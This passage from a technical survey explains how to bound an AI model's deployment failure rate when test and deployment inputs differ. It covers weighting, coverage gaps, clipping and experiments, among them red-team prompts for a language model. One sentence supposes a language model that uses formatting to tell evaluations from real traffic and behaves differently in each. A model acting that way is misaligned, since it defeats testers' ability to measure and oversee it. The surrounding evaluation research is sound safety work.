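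In the example, suppose the tester estimates the agentic weight as 7 instead of 10 and predicts an agentic failure rate of 1.5% instead of 2%, with everything else correct. The plain weighted estimate would be too low by 0.12 percentage points, the average prediction alone by 0.10, and the doubly robust estimate by 0.03.

A bad failure model can make the doubly robust estimate less accurate than the plain weighted estimate. With a predicted agentic failure rate of 6%, the same weight error would make the doubly robust estimate 0.24 points too high. If r̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to the plain weighted estimate, so a failure model helps only where its predictions are closer to the truth than zero is. A model trained on few failures may not meet that condition.

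The method does little to reduce random error when failures are rare. Even a perfect model of r(x) usually can't predict which inputs will fail, so L − r̂ varies almost as much as L. The estimate also comes with no upper bound, because the tester doesn't know how large the product bias is. Park and colleagues mention two later methods, by Yang and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues, that apply the doubly robust idea to sets of predicted labels. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues use the term "doubly robust" differently, for a training method that pulls a weighted model toward one trained without weights.

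### When no deployment sample exists yet

Before release, a developer may have no deployment inputs. Recent traffic to an earlier model can substitute for them if the users and their tasks are similar. Otherwise the developer has to assume something about the mix of deployment inputs, since the test results alone are compatible with many deployment failure rates.

A developer can assume a maximum weight and multiply the Clopper–Pearson bound on R_P by it. A developer with some idea of each weight's range can do better by taking the worst case within those ranges. Park and colleagues note that Jin and colleagues (2021) developed such a method for prediction sets, with the lower and upper limits on the weights as inputs.

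When there are only a few types of input, it is simpler to bound the failure rate of each type and leave the deployment mix open. Dividing δ = 0.05 equally among the three types in the example gives upper bounds of 0.21% for chat, 0.99% for code and 5.3% for agentic prompts. If c, d and a are the deployment shares of chat, code and agentic prompts, then

R_Q ≤ 0.21% × c + 0.99% × d + 5.3% × a.

With 95% confidence, this holds for every mix of the three types at once, provided the failure rate within each type stays the same. For the mix of 50%, 30% and 20%, the bound is about 1.5%. If agentic prompts made up 40% of deployment and chat 30%, the bound would be 2.5%.

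The developer can publish the formula before release and fill in the share of each prompt type when users arrive. Collecting a few hundred ungraded prompts in a limited release would let the developer estimate these shares rather than guess them. The formula still omits any type of prompt that was missing from the test.

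## What theory proves about deployment inputs the test set cannot contain

Weighting cannot correct for a type of prompt that never appears in the test, because there is no result to weight. The estimate leaves out every failure on such prompts, so it is the same whether the model fails on all of them or none. A tester who wants a guarantee without assuming anything about the untested prompts has to find out how common they are in deployment and count all of them as failures.

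### The support condition

The support condition requires that any set of inputs with probability zero in the test distribution also has probability zero in deployment. It refers to sets because any exact value of a continuous feature has probability zero. A maximum weight of B is a stronger condition because it requires Q(A) ≤ B × P(A) for every set of inputs A, which also rules out inputs that are present in the test but far rarer there than in deployment.

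Let U be the set of inputs that the test distribution never produces, and let r_U be the model's failure rate on them in deployment. The reweighting identity then becomes

R_Q = E_P[wL] + Q(U) × r_U.

The weighted estimate covers only the first term. Suppose that 1% of deployment prompts in the running example have audio attached, which the developer never tested, and that the other 99% keep the usual mix. Every weight falls by 1%, so the weighted estimate falls from 0.6% to 0.594%. The true rate could be anything from 0.594%, if the model never fails on audio, to 1.594%, if it always does. More test prompts from the same source would not narrow this range. The self-normalised estimate is still 0.6%, which is the failure rate on the other 99% of prompts.

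The average weight is now 0.99 instead of 1, but with 10,000 test prompts its standard error is about 0.013, so the difference would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

Comparing test and deployment inputs one feature at a time can miss a complete lack of overlap. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) show this with two numerical features in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, and the same can happen with prompts. Suppose the test is half English code prompts and half French chat prompts, while deployment is half English chat and half French code. Each language and each task makes up 50% of both populations, but no deployment prompt matches a test prompt in both language and task. A model that chooses its response format by language instead of by task would pass every test and fail on every deployment prompt. Its test results would be identical to those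 of a model that chooses by task and never fails.

Grading can also create gaps in coverage. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) corrects for test sets where only some inputs have known outcomes by also dividing each input's weight by its chance of having a known outcome. This requires every kind of input to have some chance of being graded. If graders skip all the very long transcripts, those transcripts are uncovered even though the test set contains them.

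### Counting uncovered inputs as failures

The worst-case bound takes four steps:

1. Choose a covered region C, using only features that the tester can check without grading. In the example, C could be all chat, code and agentic prompts without audio.
2. Split the deployment failure rate into failures inside and outside C.
3. Inside C, apply the reweighting identity. This part is E_P[wL 1_C], where 1_C is 1 for inputs in C and 0 for all others.
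4. Outside C, use the fact that L is at most 1. This part is at most Q(outside C).

The result is

R_Q ≤ E_P[wL 1_C] + Q(outside C).

No smaller bound is valid without further assumptions, because the model might fail on every input outside C.

The tester can use ungraded deployment inputs to bound the share that falls outside C. If 20 of 10,000 fall outside, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on their share is 0.29%, so they add about 0.29 percentage points to the upper bound on the failure rate. For 95% confidence in the total, the tester can split δ equally between the two bounds. The self-bounding inequality then gives about 1.7% for inputs inside C, and Clopper–Pearson gives 0.31% for inputs outside it. The total is 2.0%, compared with 1.57% if the tester assumes full coverage.

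A small deployment sample gives only a loose bound on the share of outside inputs, even when it contains none. If none of 500 inputs are outside, the bound is about 0.6%, as large as the whole weighted estimate. Lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 deployment inputs, though nobody would have to grade them. The tester should also fix C before looking at this sample, since choosing C to make the count of outside inputs small would invalidate the bound.

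The bound also depends on how the tester describes the inputs. If C were "all chat, code and agentic prompts" and the tester classified audio prompts as agentic, the audio prompts would count as covered and the calculation would add nothing for them.

A tester who finds it too pessimistic to assume that the model always fails outside C could instead assume a failure rate of at most 10% on audio prompts. That would lower the ceiling in the example from 1.59% to 0.69%, but the 10% would be a judgment about the model, with no support from the test data.

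### Clipping as worst-case accounting

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit B by B. Testers usually do this to reduce variance, and it makes the estimated failure rate too low if any of the clipped inputs are failures. Clipping the weights of *successes* instead gives an error in the safe direction:

1. The deployment success rate is 1 − R_Q. It is at least E_P[w(1 − L)], because the weighted average leaves out successes on uncovered inputs.
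2. Since min(w, B) is never more than w, this is at least E_P[min(w, B)(1 − L)].
3. Therefore R_Q ≤ 1 − E_P[min(w, B)(1 − L)].

This is the same accounting as before. The right-hand side can be rewritten as

E_P[min(w, B) L] + (1 − E_P[min(w, B)]).

The first term is the clipped estimate of the failure rate. The second is the share of deployment that the clipped weights don't represent, which the formula counts entirely as failures. This share is the sum of Q(U), for inputs missing from the test, and E_P[max(w − B, 0)], for the excess weight of inputs that are too rare in the test. The formula is never worse than putting every input with a weight above B outside the covered region, because it assumes failure only for the excess weight of those inputs.

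The second term is also an average over deployment inputs. An input with weight B or less contributes 0, one with weight 2B contributes 1/2, and one that never occurs in the test contributes 1. A tester who can calculate these weights can bound the average by applying any of the inequalities for variables between 0 and 1 to the contributions of ungraded deployment inputs. Estimating the two terms separately is much more precise than averaging min(w, B)(1 − L) over the test set. In the example, the test-set average has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, because it includes the uneven weights of nearly 10,000 successes.

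The bound by Hultberg and colleagues that needs no maximum weight also relies on the weighted successes. It therefore remains valid when deployment inputs are missing from the test set, as long as the tester has not rescaled the weights.

### Choosing the limit

A higher limit B leaves less of deployment unrepresented but makes the bound on the clipped failures looser. After a test with no failures, the total at 95% confidence is about

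3B/n + E_P[max(w − B, 0)] + Q(U).

Raising B by 1 adds 3/n to the first term and subtracts P(w > B) from the second. The best limit is therefore roughly where three of the n test inputs have weights above B. When the test finds failures, raising B adds more to the first term, so the best limit is somewhat lower.

Clipping the weights of the agentic prompts in the running example would be a mistake, because the test contains 200 of them. Lowering the limit from 10 to 9 would reduce one term of the bound by 0.03 percentage points and increase the other by 2. Clipping does help with the earlier prompt type that has weight 5,000 and makes up 0.5% of deployment. Without clipping, the bound after a test of 10,000 prompts with no failures would be 150%, which is useless. With a limit of 10, it is 0.30% + 0.50% = 0.80%, even if the test contains no prompts of that type.

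The tester should choose B before seeing any outcomes, ideally using a separate set of ungraded inputs. The bound holds for any value of B because B is the tester's choice rather than a property of the two populations. This is a large advantage over the earlier methods, whose bounds can be wrong if the maximum weight is set too low. But the unclipped weights still have to be correct.

### Why finite samples cannot confirm support

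A sample of deployment inputs can reveal types that the test set lacks, but finding none doesn't prove that the test set covers every type. A type that makes up 0.01% of deployment inputs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10,000. The problem is worse when inputs have many features, because almost every deployment input then differs from all the test inputs in some way, and the tester has to decide whether the difference matters.

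Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that without strong prior knowledge, the samples needed to learn a classifier under covariate shift grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the exact bound. Let N be the number of possible inputs. No algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, where ε + δ < 1/2, if

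n + m < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N).

This is true even if no weight exceeds 2 and the learner is given a very simple class of classifiers that contains a perfect one for deployment. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the class can consist of just "always 0" and "always 1", so a single labeled deployment input would identify the perfect one.

The proof uses the Left/Right problem, which *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) explains. Half of the N possible inputs have the label 0 and half have the label 1, with no pattern to them. The labeled sample comes from both halves, and the deployment sample comes from only one. The learner can find out which one only if some deployment input also appears in the labeled sample. Such an overlap becomes likely only when the samples reach a size of about √N, for the same reason that two people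 in a group of 23 probably share a birthday.

The theorem is about learning a classifier, but the same construction also rules out estimating the failure rate from too few inputs. In that construction, a model that always answers 0 fails on half of the test inputs, and its deployment failure rate is either 0% or 100%. Until the test and deployment samples share an input, the data provide no evidence about which rate is correct. With 100 yes-or-no features, N is 2^100, and at ε = δ = 0.05 the bound is about 10^15 inputs.

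A small change to the puzzle makes it about support, meaning which inputs the test distribution can produce. Suppose deployment inputs are spread evenly over all N possibilities, and test inputs are spread evenly over either all of them or a random half. Until some input appears twice, the two cases can't be told apart from the samples, even though the test distribution misses none of the deployment inputs in the first case and 50% of them in the second.

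Pagnoni and colleagues argue that people read too much into the hardness result. It shows that some problems are hard under covariate shift, but the problem in the proof is also hard without shift, because its labels follow no pattern. They prove that if a class of classifiers is efficiently learnable without shift, it remains so under a shift with maximum weight B, and the resources needed grow only polynomially with B. This is because the deployment error is at most B times the test error, so a low enough test error guarantees a low deployment error.

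This objection is fair for learning but less helpful for testing a finished model, whose failure rate the tester cannot lower by collecting more data. In the puzzle, the upper bound on the deployment failure rate is B times the test failure rate, or 2 × 50% = 100%, which rules nothing out. The bound is useful for a model that rarely fails, but only if the tester knows B, which cannot be determined from the sample.

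Dong and Liu (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case results overemphasize hard but rare cases. They instead average a learner's error over a distribution of possible problems, and measure difficulty by how uncertain the deployment labels remain after the learner has seen both samples. This seems a reasonable way to predict typical performance, but as a safety guarantee it would be only as reliable as the assumed distribution of problems.

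*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar limit for a system that may decline to answer. The operator wants a guarantee that the system will answer at least a certain share of deployment inputs and keep its error rate on those answers below a target. If the operator knows only a maximum weight, no procedure can provide this guarantee across all such problems, however large the sample. A guarantee becomes possible if the operator specifies a fixed number of groups in advance and assumes the weight is constant within each.

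### Overlap in high dimensions

*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies the same condition in causal inference, where researchers compare treated people with similar untreated people. Recording more characteristics of each person makes the comparison fairer but makes it harder to find similar people in both groups. Testers face the same tradeoff when they describe inputs in more detail.

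Their main result limits how far the feature averages of two overlapping populations can differ. A version for test and deployment needs only a maximum weight:

1. Take any weighted sum of the features, Z. The difference between its deployment and test means is E_P[(w − 1)(Z − E_P[Z])].
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √E_P[(w − 1)²] times the standard deviation of Z in the test.
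3. Since w² ≤ Bw and the average weight is 1, E_P[(w − 1)²] is at most B − 1.

It follows that if the features are uncorrelated and measured in standard deviations, the squared shifts in their means add up to at most B − 1. With a maximum weight of 10 and 100 features, the average shift is at most 0.3 standard deviations per feature. With 10,000 features, the limit is 0.03. Assuming a maximum weight of 10 can seem mild, but with many features it implies that nearly all the means are almost the same in deployment as in the test. A few features can still shift a lot if the rest barely move, and the limit is much looser if the features are strongly correlated.

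### What a good classifier reveals

High accuracy in the classifier that estimates the weights can also be a warning sign of missing support. If no weight exceeds B, then no classifier can distinguish between equal numbers of test and deployment inputs with accuracy above 1 − 1/(2B), which is 95% for B = 10. This limit is adapted from a similar one that D'Amour and colleagues prove for overlap in both directions.

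The formula also gives a minimum for B from the classifier's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 99%, some weights are at least 50. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 held-out inputs, the rule of 3 puts its error rate below 0.3%, so B is at least 167. The 3B/n formula would then give an upper bound of at least 5% on the deployment failure rate, even after a test of 10,000 inputs without a failure. A tester would also see no mistakes from the classifier if the two populations didn't overlap at all.

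A classifier that does poorly at telling test inputs from deployment inputs may have missed the features that distinguish them, so its inaccuracy is not evidence of good overlap. An accurate classifier may be relying on something irrelevant to performance, such as a date format. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one feature determines performance and overlaps well, while a second, irrelevant feature has entirely separate ranges in the two populations. Weighting on both features always gives an estimate of zero, while weighting on the first alone gives the right answer.

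### Alternatives to the worst case

The table shows what some other approaches would give for the 1% of audio prompts, ignoring sampling error in the rest of the estimate.

| Approach | What it assumes about audio prompts | Highest failure rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | Nothing | 1.59% |
| Treat them as agentic prompts | They fail as often as tested agentic prompts | 0.61% |
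| Add the total variation distance between P and Q | Nothing | 30.7% |
| Refuse to answer them | The system recognises all of them | 0.60% of answered prompts |
| Grade 300 and find no failures | The 300 are a random sample of them | 0.60% |

Another option is to assume that similar inputs have similar chances of failure. If the chance changes by at most λ per unit of distance, an untested input at distance D from a tested one has a chance of failure at most λD higher than the tested input's. The tester must choose the measure of distance and λ, and cannot check either choice where there are no results.

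Smoothness alone doesn't overcome the problem of many features. The survey gives a version of Ben-David and Urner's bound for smooth labels that replaces N with (λ + 1)^d, where d is the number of features, each scaled from 0 to 1. If λ = 2, inputs with different labels must be at least half a unit apart. With ε = δ = 0.05, the minimum is then about 217 inputs for 10 features and 6 × 10^23 for 100.

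### Coarser features and slices

If the tester describes inputs more coarsely, new ones can fall into groups that the test already covers. Chen and colleagues build their method, Mandoline, on this idea. It relies on the tester's knowledge of what has changed:

1. The tester writes slicing functions, which are simple yes-or-no questions about an input, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not".
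2. Each input becomes a list of answers, and the method compares how often the answers occur in the test and in deployment.
3. Using half of the test set and the deployment sample, it fits a weight that depends only on the answers and on chosen pairs of them. The tester can also enter how often each question gives a wrong answer, and the method adjusts for it.
4. It applies the weights to the results in the other half of the test set.

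The estimate is correct if the slices capture every property that has changed and affects performance, and if every relevant combination of slice answers that occurs in deployment also occurs in the test set. Chen and colleagues' error bound accounts for properties the tester left out. It includes a term for how much the frequency of those properties differs between the test set and deployment among inputs with the same slice answers.

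In the example, treating audio prompts as agentic gives an estimate of 0.61% but doesn't remove any of the uncertainty. The term for hidden properties is 2 percentage points, twice what the worst-case bound adds for the same prompts. The method therefore gives a better estimate when the tester understands the shift, as it did in most of the researchers' experiments, but not a better guarantee. It can also miss changes in how properties combine. In the case with English and French prompts, separate slices for language and task would show no change, so every weight would be 1.

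Some researchers find the coarser features by training a neural network to produce ones that make the two samples hard to tell apart. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) uses this as a heuristic to keep the weights small. Johansson and colleagues show why it can't replace evidence of support. In their example, dropping either of two features makes the samples look identical, but the remaining rule works in deployment in one case and always fails there in the other, and the available data do not show which is which. For example, it is unsafe to drop a seemingly irrelevant feature like formatting if a language model uses it to tell evaluations from real traffic and behaves differently in the two.

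### Bounds over all nearby distributions

A tester can avoid estimating weights by assuming that the deployment distribution lies within some distance of the test distribution, then calculating the highest failure rate for any distribution within that distance. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) writes this rate as the test failure rate plus the most that any distribution in the chosen set can add to it.

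The choice of distance determines whether the bound covers missing inputs. One common choice is the chi-squared divergence, E_P[w²] − 1. For a set with this divergence as its limit, the bound is

R_Q ≤ R_P + √((E_P[w²] − 1) R_P(1 − R_P)).

With the original weights in the running example, this gives 6.4%, about ten times the true rate, because it allows the shift to favor exactly the prompts on which the model fails. It also does not cover audio prompts. The chi-squared divergence and the KL divergence of Q from P are both infinite if any deployment inputs are missing from the test, so any finite limit on either one requires the support condition.

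The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of inputs under P and Q, so it accounts for missing inputs. But it is 30.5% in the example with audio prompts, mostly because of the known change in the mix. Reweighting for the known change and assuming the worst case only for the uncovered 1% brings the bound back to about 1.6%.

Domain adaptation theory also has a distance that counts only the differences that matter to a given class of models. The resulting bound doesn't need the support condition, but it includes the lowest combined error that a single model in the class can achieve on both populations, which the tester can't calculate without deployment labels. The survey describes a case where this combined error is large. Test and deployment inputs alternate along a line and have opposite labels. No threshold can separate the two samples, so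 the distance is tiny, but the best threshold for the test inputs is wrong on almost every deployment input.

Worst-case sets can also be too cautious to be useful. In 1,024 simulated settings, Liu, Qiao and colleagues found that a baseline using such sets never issued a guarantee. Their own method issued one in 583 settings with known weights but in only 8 with estimated weights, and none of these guarantees was wrong. Simply plugging in estimated weights produced statistically significant violations in 662 settings.

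### Restricting deployment or grading more inputs

If the system refuses audio prompts or passes them to a person, they no longer contribute to the failure rate. The self-normalised estimate of 0.6% then describes the prompts the model answers. The drawback is that the model no longer serves audio prompts, and the filter has to detect uncovered inputs reliably when they arrive.

When test and deployment inputs are easy to tell apart, limiting the weights can exclude most deployment inputs. D'Amour and colleagues prove that restricting a study to well-matched people may mean discarding most of its participants. Their argument, adapted to testing, shows that the share of deployment inputs with weights of at most B is no more than 2B times the error rate of the best classifier for telling the two kinds of input apart. If that classifier is 99% accurate, a developer who accepts only inputs with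 weights of at most 10 can serve at most 20% of deployment inputs.

Grading some of the uncovered inputs reduces the uncertainty. If the model doesn't fail on any of 300 randomly chosen audio prompts, the 95% bound on its failure rate for audio prompts is 1%, and their contribution to the overall bound drops from 1 percentage point to 0.01. Since only 1% of deployment prompts have audio, finding 300 requires searching about 30,000, but only the 300 need grading. Before release, there are no deployment prompts to collect. The developer can write some audio prompts, but the result then depends on whether users' audio prompts are as likely to cause failures as the developer's.

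## Experiments with constructed shifts

In a constructed shift, researchers choose how the test and deployment inputs differ, hide the deployment labels from the method, and use them afterwards to check its estimate. Such an experiment can show whether an upper bound on the failure rate works when its assumptions hold, and how conservative it has to be, but not whether the assumptions will hold for real users. In most of these experiments, weighting kept the failure rate within the stated limit or brought it closer to that limit, but the results depend heavily on how the tester estimates the weights.

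In many of the experiments, the researchers set a limit on the failure rate, then adjust the model until the upper bound on its failure rate falls to that limit. If the model then fails on more than the permitted share of deployment inputs, the bound was too low.

### Sets of image labels

In 2022, Park and colleagues tested their interval weights on classifiers that output a set of possible labels for each image. A failure is a set that doesn't contain the correct label. Larger sets fail less often but are less useful, so they aimed to find the smallest sets for which the upper bound on the failure rate is 10%. They set δ to 0.00001, far stricter than the usual 0.05.

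The first dataset, DomainNet, has images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. The test set was 50,000 labeled images in all six styles, and each style in turn served as the deployment population. The second dataset, ImageNet, has 1,000 labels. Here the test set was 20,000 ordinary images, and the deployment images were either distorted in one of 13 ways or altered by small changes calculated to fool a classifier.

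The table gives the average failure rate and the average number of labels per set over 100 trials. The results in the last three columns were obtained with rejection sampling.

| Deployment images | Shift ignored | B times Clopper–Pearson | Raw classifier weights | Binned weights | Interval weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the test | 9.4%, 11 | 9.3%, 11 | 9.4%, 11 | 9.4%, 11 | 7.0%, 17 |
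| Sketches | 14.2%, 13 | 2.0%, 142 | 9.7%, 28 | 10.5%, 26 | 7.8%, 40 |
| Paintings | 15.9%, 15 | 2.5%, 125 | 9.6%, 38 | 10.3%, 35 | 7.6%, 53 |
| Quick drawings | 6.9%, 6 | 2.1%, 24 | 8.8%, 4 | 8.7%, 4 | 6.7%, 6 |
| Photographs | 7.9%, 9 | 3.2%, 48 | 8.0%, 9 | 8.7%, 7 | 6.8%, 12 |
| Clip art | 10.5%, 10 | 0%, 345 | 8.0%, 19 | 8.6%, 15 | 6.0%, 26 |
| Infographics | 36.3%, 36 | 0%, 345 | 8.5%, 203 | 10.7%, 177 | 7.8%, 216 |
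| ImageNet, changed to fool a classifier | 9.0%, 6 | 0%, 1,000 | 0%, 1,000 | 7.4%, 8 | 4.9%, 14 |
| ImageNet, distorted | 12.7%, 9 | 0%, 1,000 | 0%, 1,000 | 9.5%, 16 | 6.1%, 36 |

When the shift was ignored, the failure rate exceeded the limit in five of the eight shifted populations. The worst case was infographics, where more than a third of the sets lacked the correct label. Interval weights reduced the failure rate there to 7.8%, but the sets contained 216 of the 345 labels and would be of little use.

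These sets are huge mainly because the model's single best guess is wrong for 71% of infographics. Judging by the other columns, any method would need about 185 labels per set to get the failure rate down to 10%. Even a tester who knew the weights exactly could use only the roughly 4,400 infographics in the test set, and at this confidence level a sample of that size requires an observed failure rate of about 8.1%. The uncertainty in the weights therefore enlarged the infographic sets very little. It had a larger effect when there was no shift to correct, where interval weights raised the average set size from 11 labels to 17.

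A method can average below 10% and still violate its guarantee. With δ at 0.00001, even one trial in a hundred above 10% would be strong evidence that the bound was invalid. Park and colleagues found that only interval weights and B times Clopper–Pearson stayed within the limit in every trial for every DomainNet style. However, a hundred trials are far too few to confirm a violation rate as low as 1 in 100,000. By the rule of 3, a hundred independent trials without a violation show only that the rate is below about 3%.

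### Unreliable large weights

On both ImageNet shifts, two methods returned all 1,000 labels for every image, so their sets never failed but were useless. A large maximum weight would be enough to cause this. To show that the failure rate is below 10% at this confidence level, rejection sampling must keep at least 110 images, even if none fails. With 20,000 test images and weights that average 1, it will typically keep fewer than that once the maximum weight exceeds about 180. B times Clopper–Pearson can no longer show a failure rate below 10% once the maximum weight exceeds about 174. A classifier can easily produce weights this large when it separates ordinary images from distorted ones almost perfectly.

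Park and colleagues think the cause was poorly calibrated weights, and their results with binning support this. They sorted the images into ten bins by classifier weight, then replaced every weight in a bin with the bin's share of deployment images divided by its share of test images. Since each bin held a tenth of the test images, no weight could exceed 10. On the distorted images, binning reduced the sets from 1,000 labels to 16, with an average failure rate of 9.5%.

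But binning introduces its own error. Infographics make up only 8.8% of the test images, so even with a perfect classifier, about 12% of the top bin would be other images, which get the same weight as the infographics. Those images are easier, which may partly explain why binned weights exceeded the limit on infographics. Interval weights, which leave a margin for error, stayed within it.

A simulation in the same paper tests the effect of estimating the weights separately from the rest of the method. Each input had 2,048 features, and only the first one shifted, with its standard deviation falling from 5 in the test to 1 in deployment. The true weights never exceed 5. With the true weights, rejection sampling kept the failure rate below its limit of 1%, as expected from the theory. With weights from a classifier, the failure rate was also below the limit but close to zero, which means that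 the sets were much larger than necessary. Interval weights brought the rate closer to the limit without exceeding it.

### Fraud data with a known selection rule

In 2025, Almeida and colleagues constructed a shift that satisfies the covariate shift assumption. They divided a public dataset of bank account fraud into three groups, with low, medium and high credit risk scores. Each record's chance of entering a group depended only on its score, so records with the same features are equally likely to be fraudulent in every group. They used each group in turn as the deployment population and the other two as the test data.

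The researchers set the detector's threshold so that, with 95% confidence, it would flag at most 5% of legitimate transactions. They repeated this 1,000 times with different samples of labeled data and took the 95th percentile of the deployment false-positive rate across these runs. For a valid method, this percentile should be no higher than 5%.

Without weighting, the 95th percentile in the high-risk group was about 10%, twice the limit. In the low-risk and medium-risk groups, the unweighted method was too cautious and missed fraud it could have caught. With weighting, the 95th percentile stayed within the limit in the low-risk and high-risk groups but exceeded it by about 0.25 percentage points in the medium-risk group.

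Almeida and colleagues suspect that errors in the estimated weights caused the violation. Their selection rule gives the true weights, so they could test this explanation by repeating the experiment with those. All 1,000 runs for a group used the same estimated weights, so the experiment shows how the results vary with the labeled sample but not with the unlabeled one. Another unlabeled sample from the same populations might have produced a larger violation or none.

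Direct weighting with the betting test consistently missed less fraud than rejection sampling, whereas in the running example with 10,000 prompts, rejection sampling typically gave a slightly lower bound. The results probably differ because false positives were far more common here than failures are in that example, and because a few very large estimated weights would force rejection sampling to discard most of the data. Neither method required much computation. Estimating the weights took six to ten minutes per group on a desktop chip, and each run of the weighted test took a fraction of a second.

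### The same images with different weights

Almeida and colleagues also repeated the DomainNet experiment with Park and colleagues' model and the same 10% limit, but at 95% confidence. Weighting met the limit only for photographs and quick drawings, the two styles on which Park and colleagues' unweighted sets were already safe. For the other four styles, weighting brought the failure rate closer to the limit but left it too high.

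Covariate shift should hold almost exactly for whole images in this dataset, because every deployment style is also in the test set and the style is usually obvious from the image. The researchers conclude that it doesn't hold, but the problem is more likely to be the features they used for weighting, which were the model's class scores. A photograph and an infographic can have similar scores even though the model is wrong much more often on infographics. Photographs would then receive some of the weight that should go to infographics, making the estimated failure rate too low.

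If this is right, the result is evidence against using class scores as features, but not much evidence about weighting in general. Park and colleagues estimated their weights from the 2,048 features in the network's last hidden layer, which probably retain more information about style. But the two experiments differ in other ways too. Park and colleagues used a much stricter confidence level and left a margin for errors in the weights, while Almeida and colleagues treated their estimated weights as correct.

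The excess over the limit is at most the total variation distance between the real deployment population and the reweighted test population, apart from the usual chance of an unlucky test sample. A tester can't calculate this distance without deployment labels.

Direct weighting again gave smaller sets than rejection sampling, with similar failure rates. Almeida and colleagues warn that this efficiency can make violations worse when the covariate shift assumption fails. A looser bound has slack that can absorb an error in the assumptions, but that slack disappears as the labeled sample grows, leaving the error in place.

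### Choosing the features

Chen and colleagues had already studied the choice of features with Mandoline, which weights inputs by the answers to yes-or-no questions (called slices) about them. They compared it with three standard methods that estimate weights from a larger set of features. They estimated a model's accuracy in deployment and did not calculate upper bounds. The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points.

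| Task | Shift ignored | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Least-squares weights | Slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, more blurry photos | 1.74 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| Toxic comments, different groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs, three possible answers | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Sentence pairs, two possible answers | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

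In the first task, the share of blurry photos rose from 1% in the test to 30% in deployment. The model misclassified 2.5% of sharp photos and 9% of blurry ones, so its failure rate rose from 2.6% to 4.4%. A single slice for blurriness recovered nearly all of this difference. Two of the standard methods did no better than ignoring the shift. One of them was kernel mean matching, which Almeida and colleagues later used for their fraud data.

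This comparison favors slices, because the researchers used the same blurriness label to create the shift and to correct it. Slices had a similar advantage on the toxic comments, where they were based on the eight identity groups whose frequencies the researchers had changed, but classifier weights were more accurate. Replacing the annotated groups with simple keyword searches made little difference, and the error with keywords was 0.10 points.

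In the sentence-pair task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. This task is harder because the researchers had no list of what had changed between the test and deployment data. The test examples came from a single genre of text and the deployment examples from several. The researchers defined the slices using only the model's predictions and how uncertain they were. Across eight models, the largest error with three possible answers was 5.9 points using slices and at least 14.6 points using any other method. With two possible answers, all three standard methods were worse on average than making no correction.

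Poorly chosen slices can leave a very large error. In another experiment, every deployment pair had a second sentence made up of words from the first. The second sentence didn't follow from the first in half of these pairs, compared with only 1.7% of similar pairs in the original test data. The researchers moved 1% of the deployment examples into the test set so that it would contain some of the missing kind.

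A slice that only detected shared words gave an estimate that was off by 16.9 points, because it didn't account for the change in correct answers among pairs with shared words. Adding slices for negation and word order, for sentence structure, and for the model's uncertainty reduced the error in steps to 5.9 points. Adding the output of a classifier trained to recognise deployment examples reduced it to 0.6 points. The researchers could see this improvement only because they had the deployment labels. A tester without them would have had several estimates and no direct way to tell which was closest.

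### Red-team prompts for a language model

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) applied rejection sampling to a language model. They had toxicity scores for its answers to 40,000 prompts from an ordinary chat dataset, and wanted a bound for 38,961 red-team prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful answers. They estimated weight ranges with Park and colleagues' method, used the middle of each range for rejection sampling, then raised the bound to allow for errors in the weights.

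Covariate shift holds almost by definition in this experiment. The same model answers every prompt and the same program scores the answers, so a given prompt is equally likely to get a toxic answer in either dataset. The support condition is less certain, because some kinds of attack may never occur in ordinary chat.

Zollo and colleagues bounded the median toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring the shift gave an upper bound of 0.00078, slightly below the 0.00083 they measured on held-out red-team prompts. The weighted bound was 0.0154, which is valid but about 19 times the measured value. They say it could still be useful to a company that, for example, only needs to show that the median is below 0.025.

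This is weak evidence about failure rates. The median can be low even if the answers to almost half of the prompts are highly toxic, and the worst few answers usually matter most in a safety test. The comparison also covers only one system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes each user's message.

The image and fraud experiments measure failure rates, but with limits of 5% and 10%. At the 10% limit, the 50,000 DomainNet test images include roughly 4,700 failures when there is no shift, while the running example has only 21. These experiments therefore give little evidence of how well weighting works when the tester has few failures.

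### Tests from 2026

More recent experiments have mostly tested systems that act on only some inputs. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) studied methods for selecting which of a model's predictions to trust while limiting the average loss from those predictions. In their drug-discovery experiments, the loss was the cost of pursuing a molecule that turned out to be inactive. They created a shift by making molecules with molecular weights further from 400 more common in deployment, then estimated the importance weights with a classifier. Over 100 repetitions, the average loss stayed within the limit.

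The shift was mild, however. No molecule's importance weight could be more than twice another's, so the effective sample size under the standard formula would be at least 89% of the actual number. Bai and Jin also simulated three more complicated shifts with 1,000 labeled inputs, and the average loss again stayed within its limits. In at least one of these, the largest weight could be at most about six times the smallest. Neither experiment tests the very uneven weights that cause most of the problems in theory.

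Their guarantee is also weaker than an upper bound at a stated confidence, because it limits the loss only on average over many repetitions. A developer who runs the procedure once could see a loss above the limit. The weaker guarantee lets the system rely on the model more often. In simulations without a shift, methods based on high-confidence bounds used far fewer of the model's predictions.

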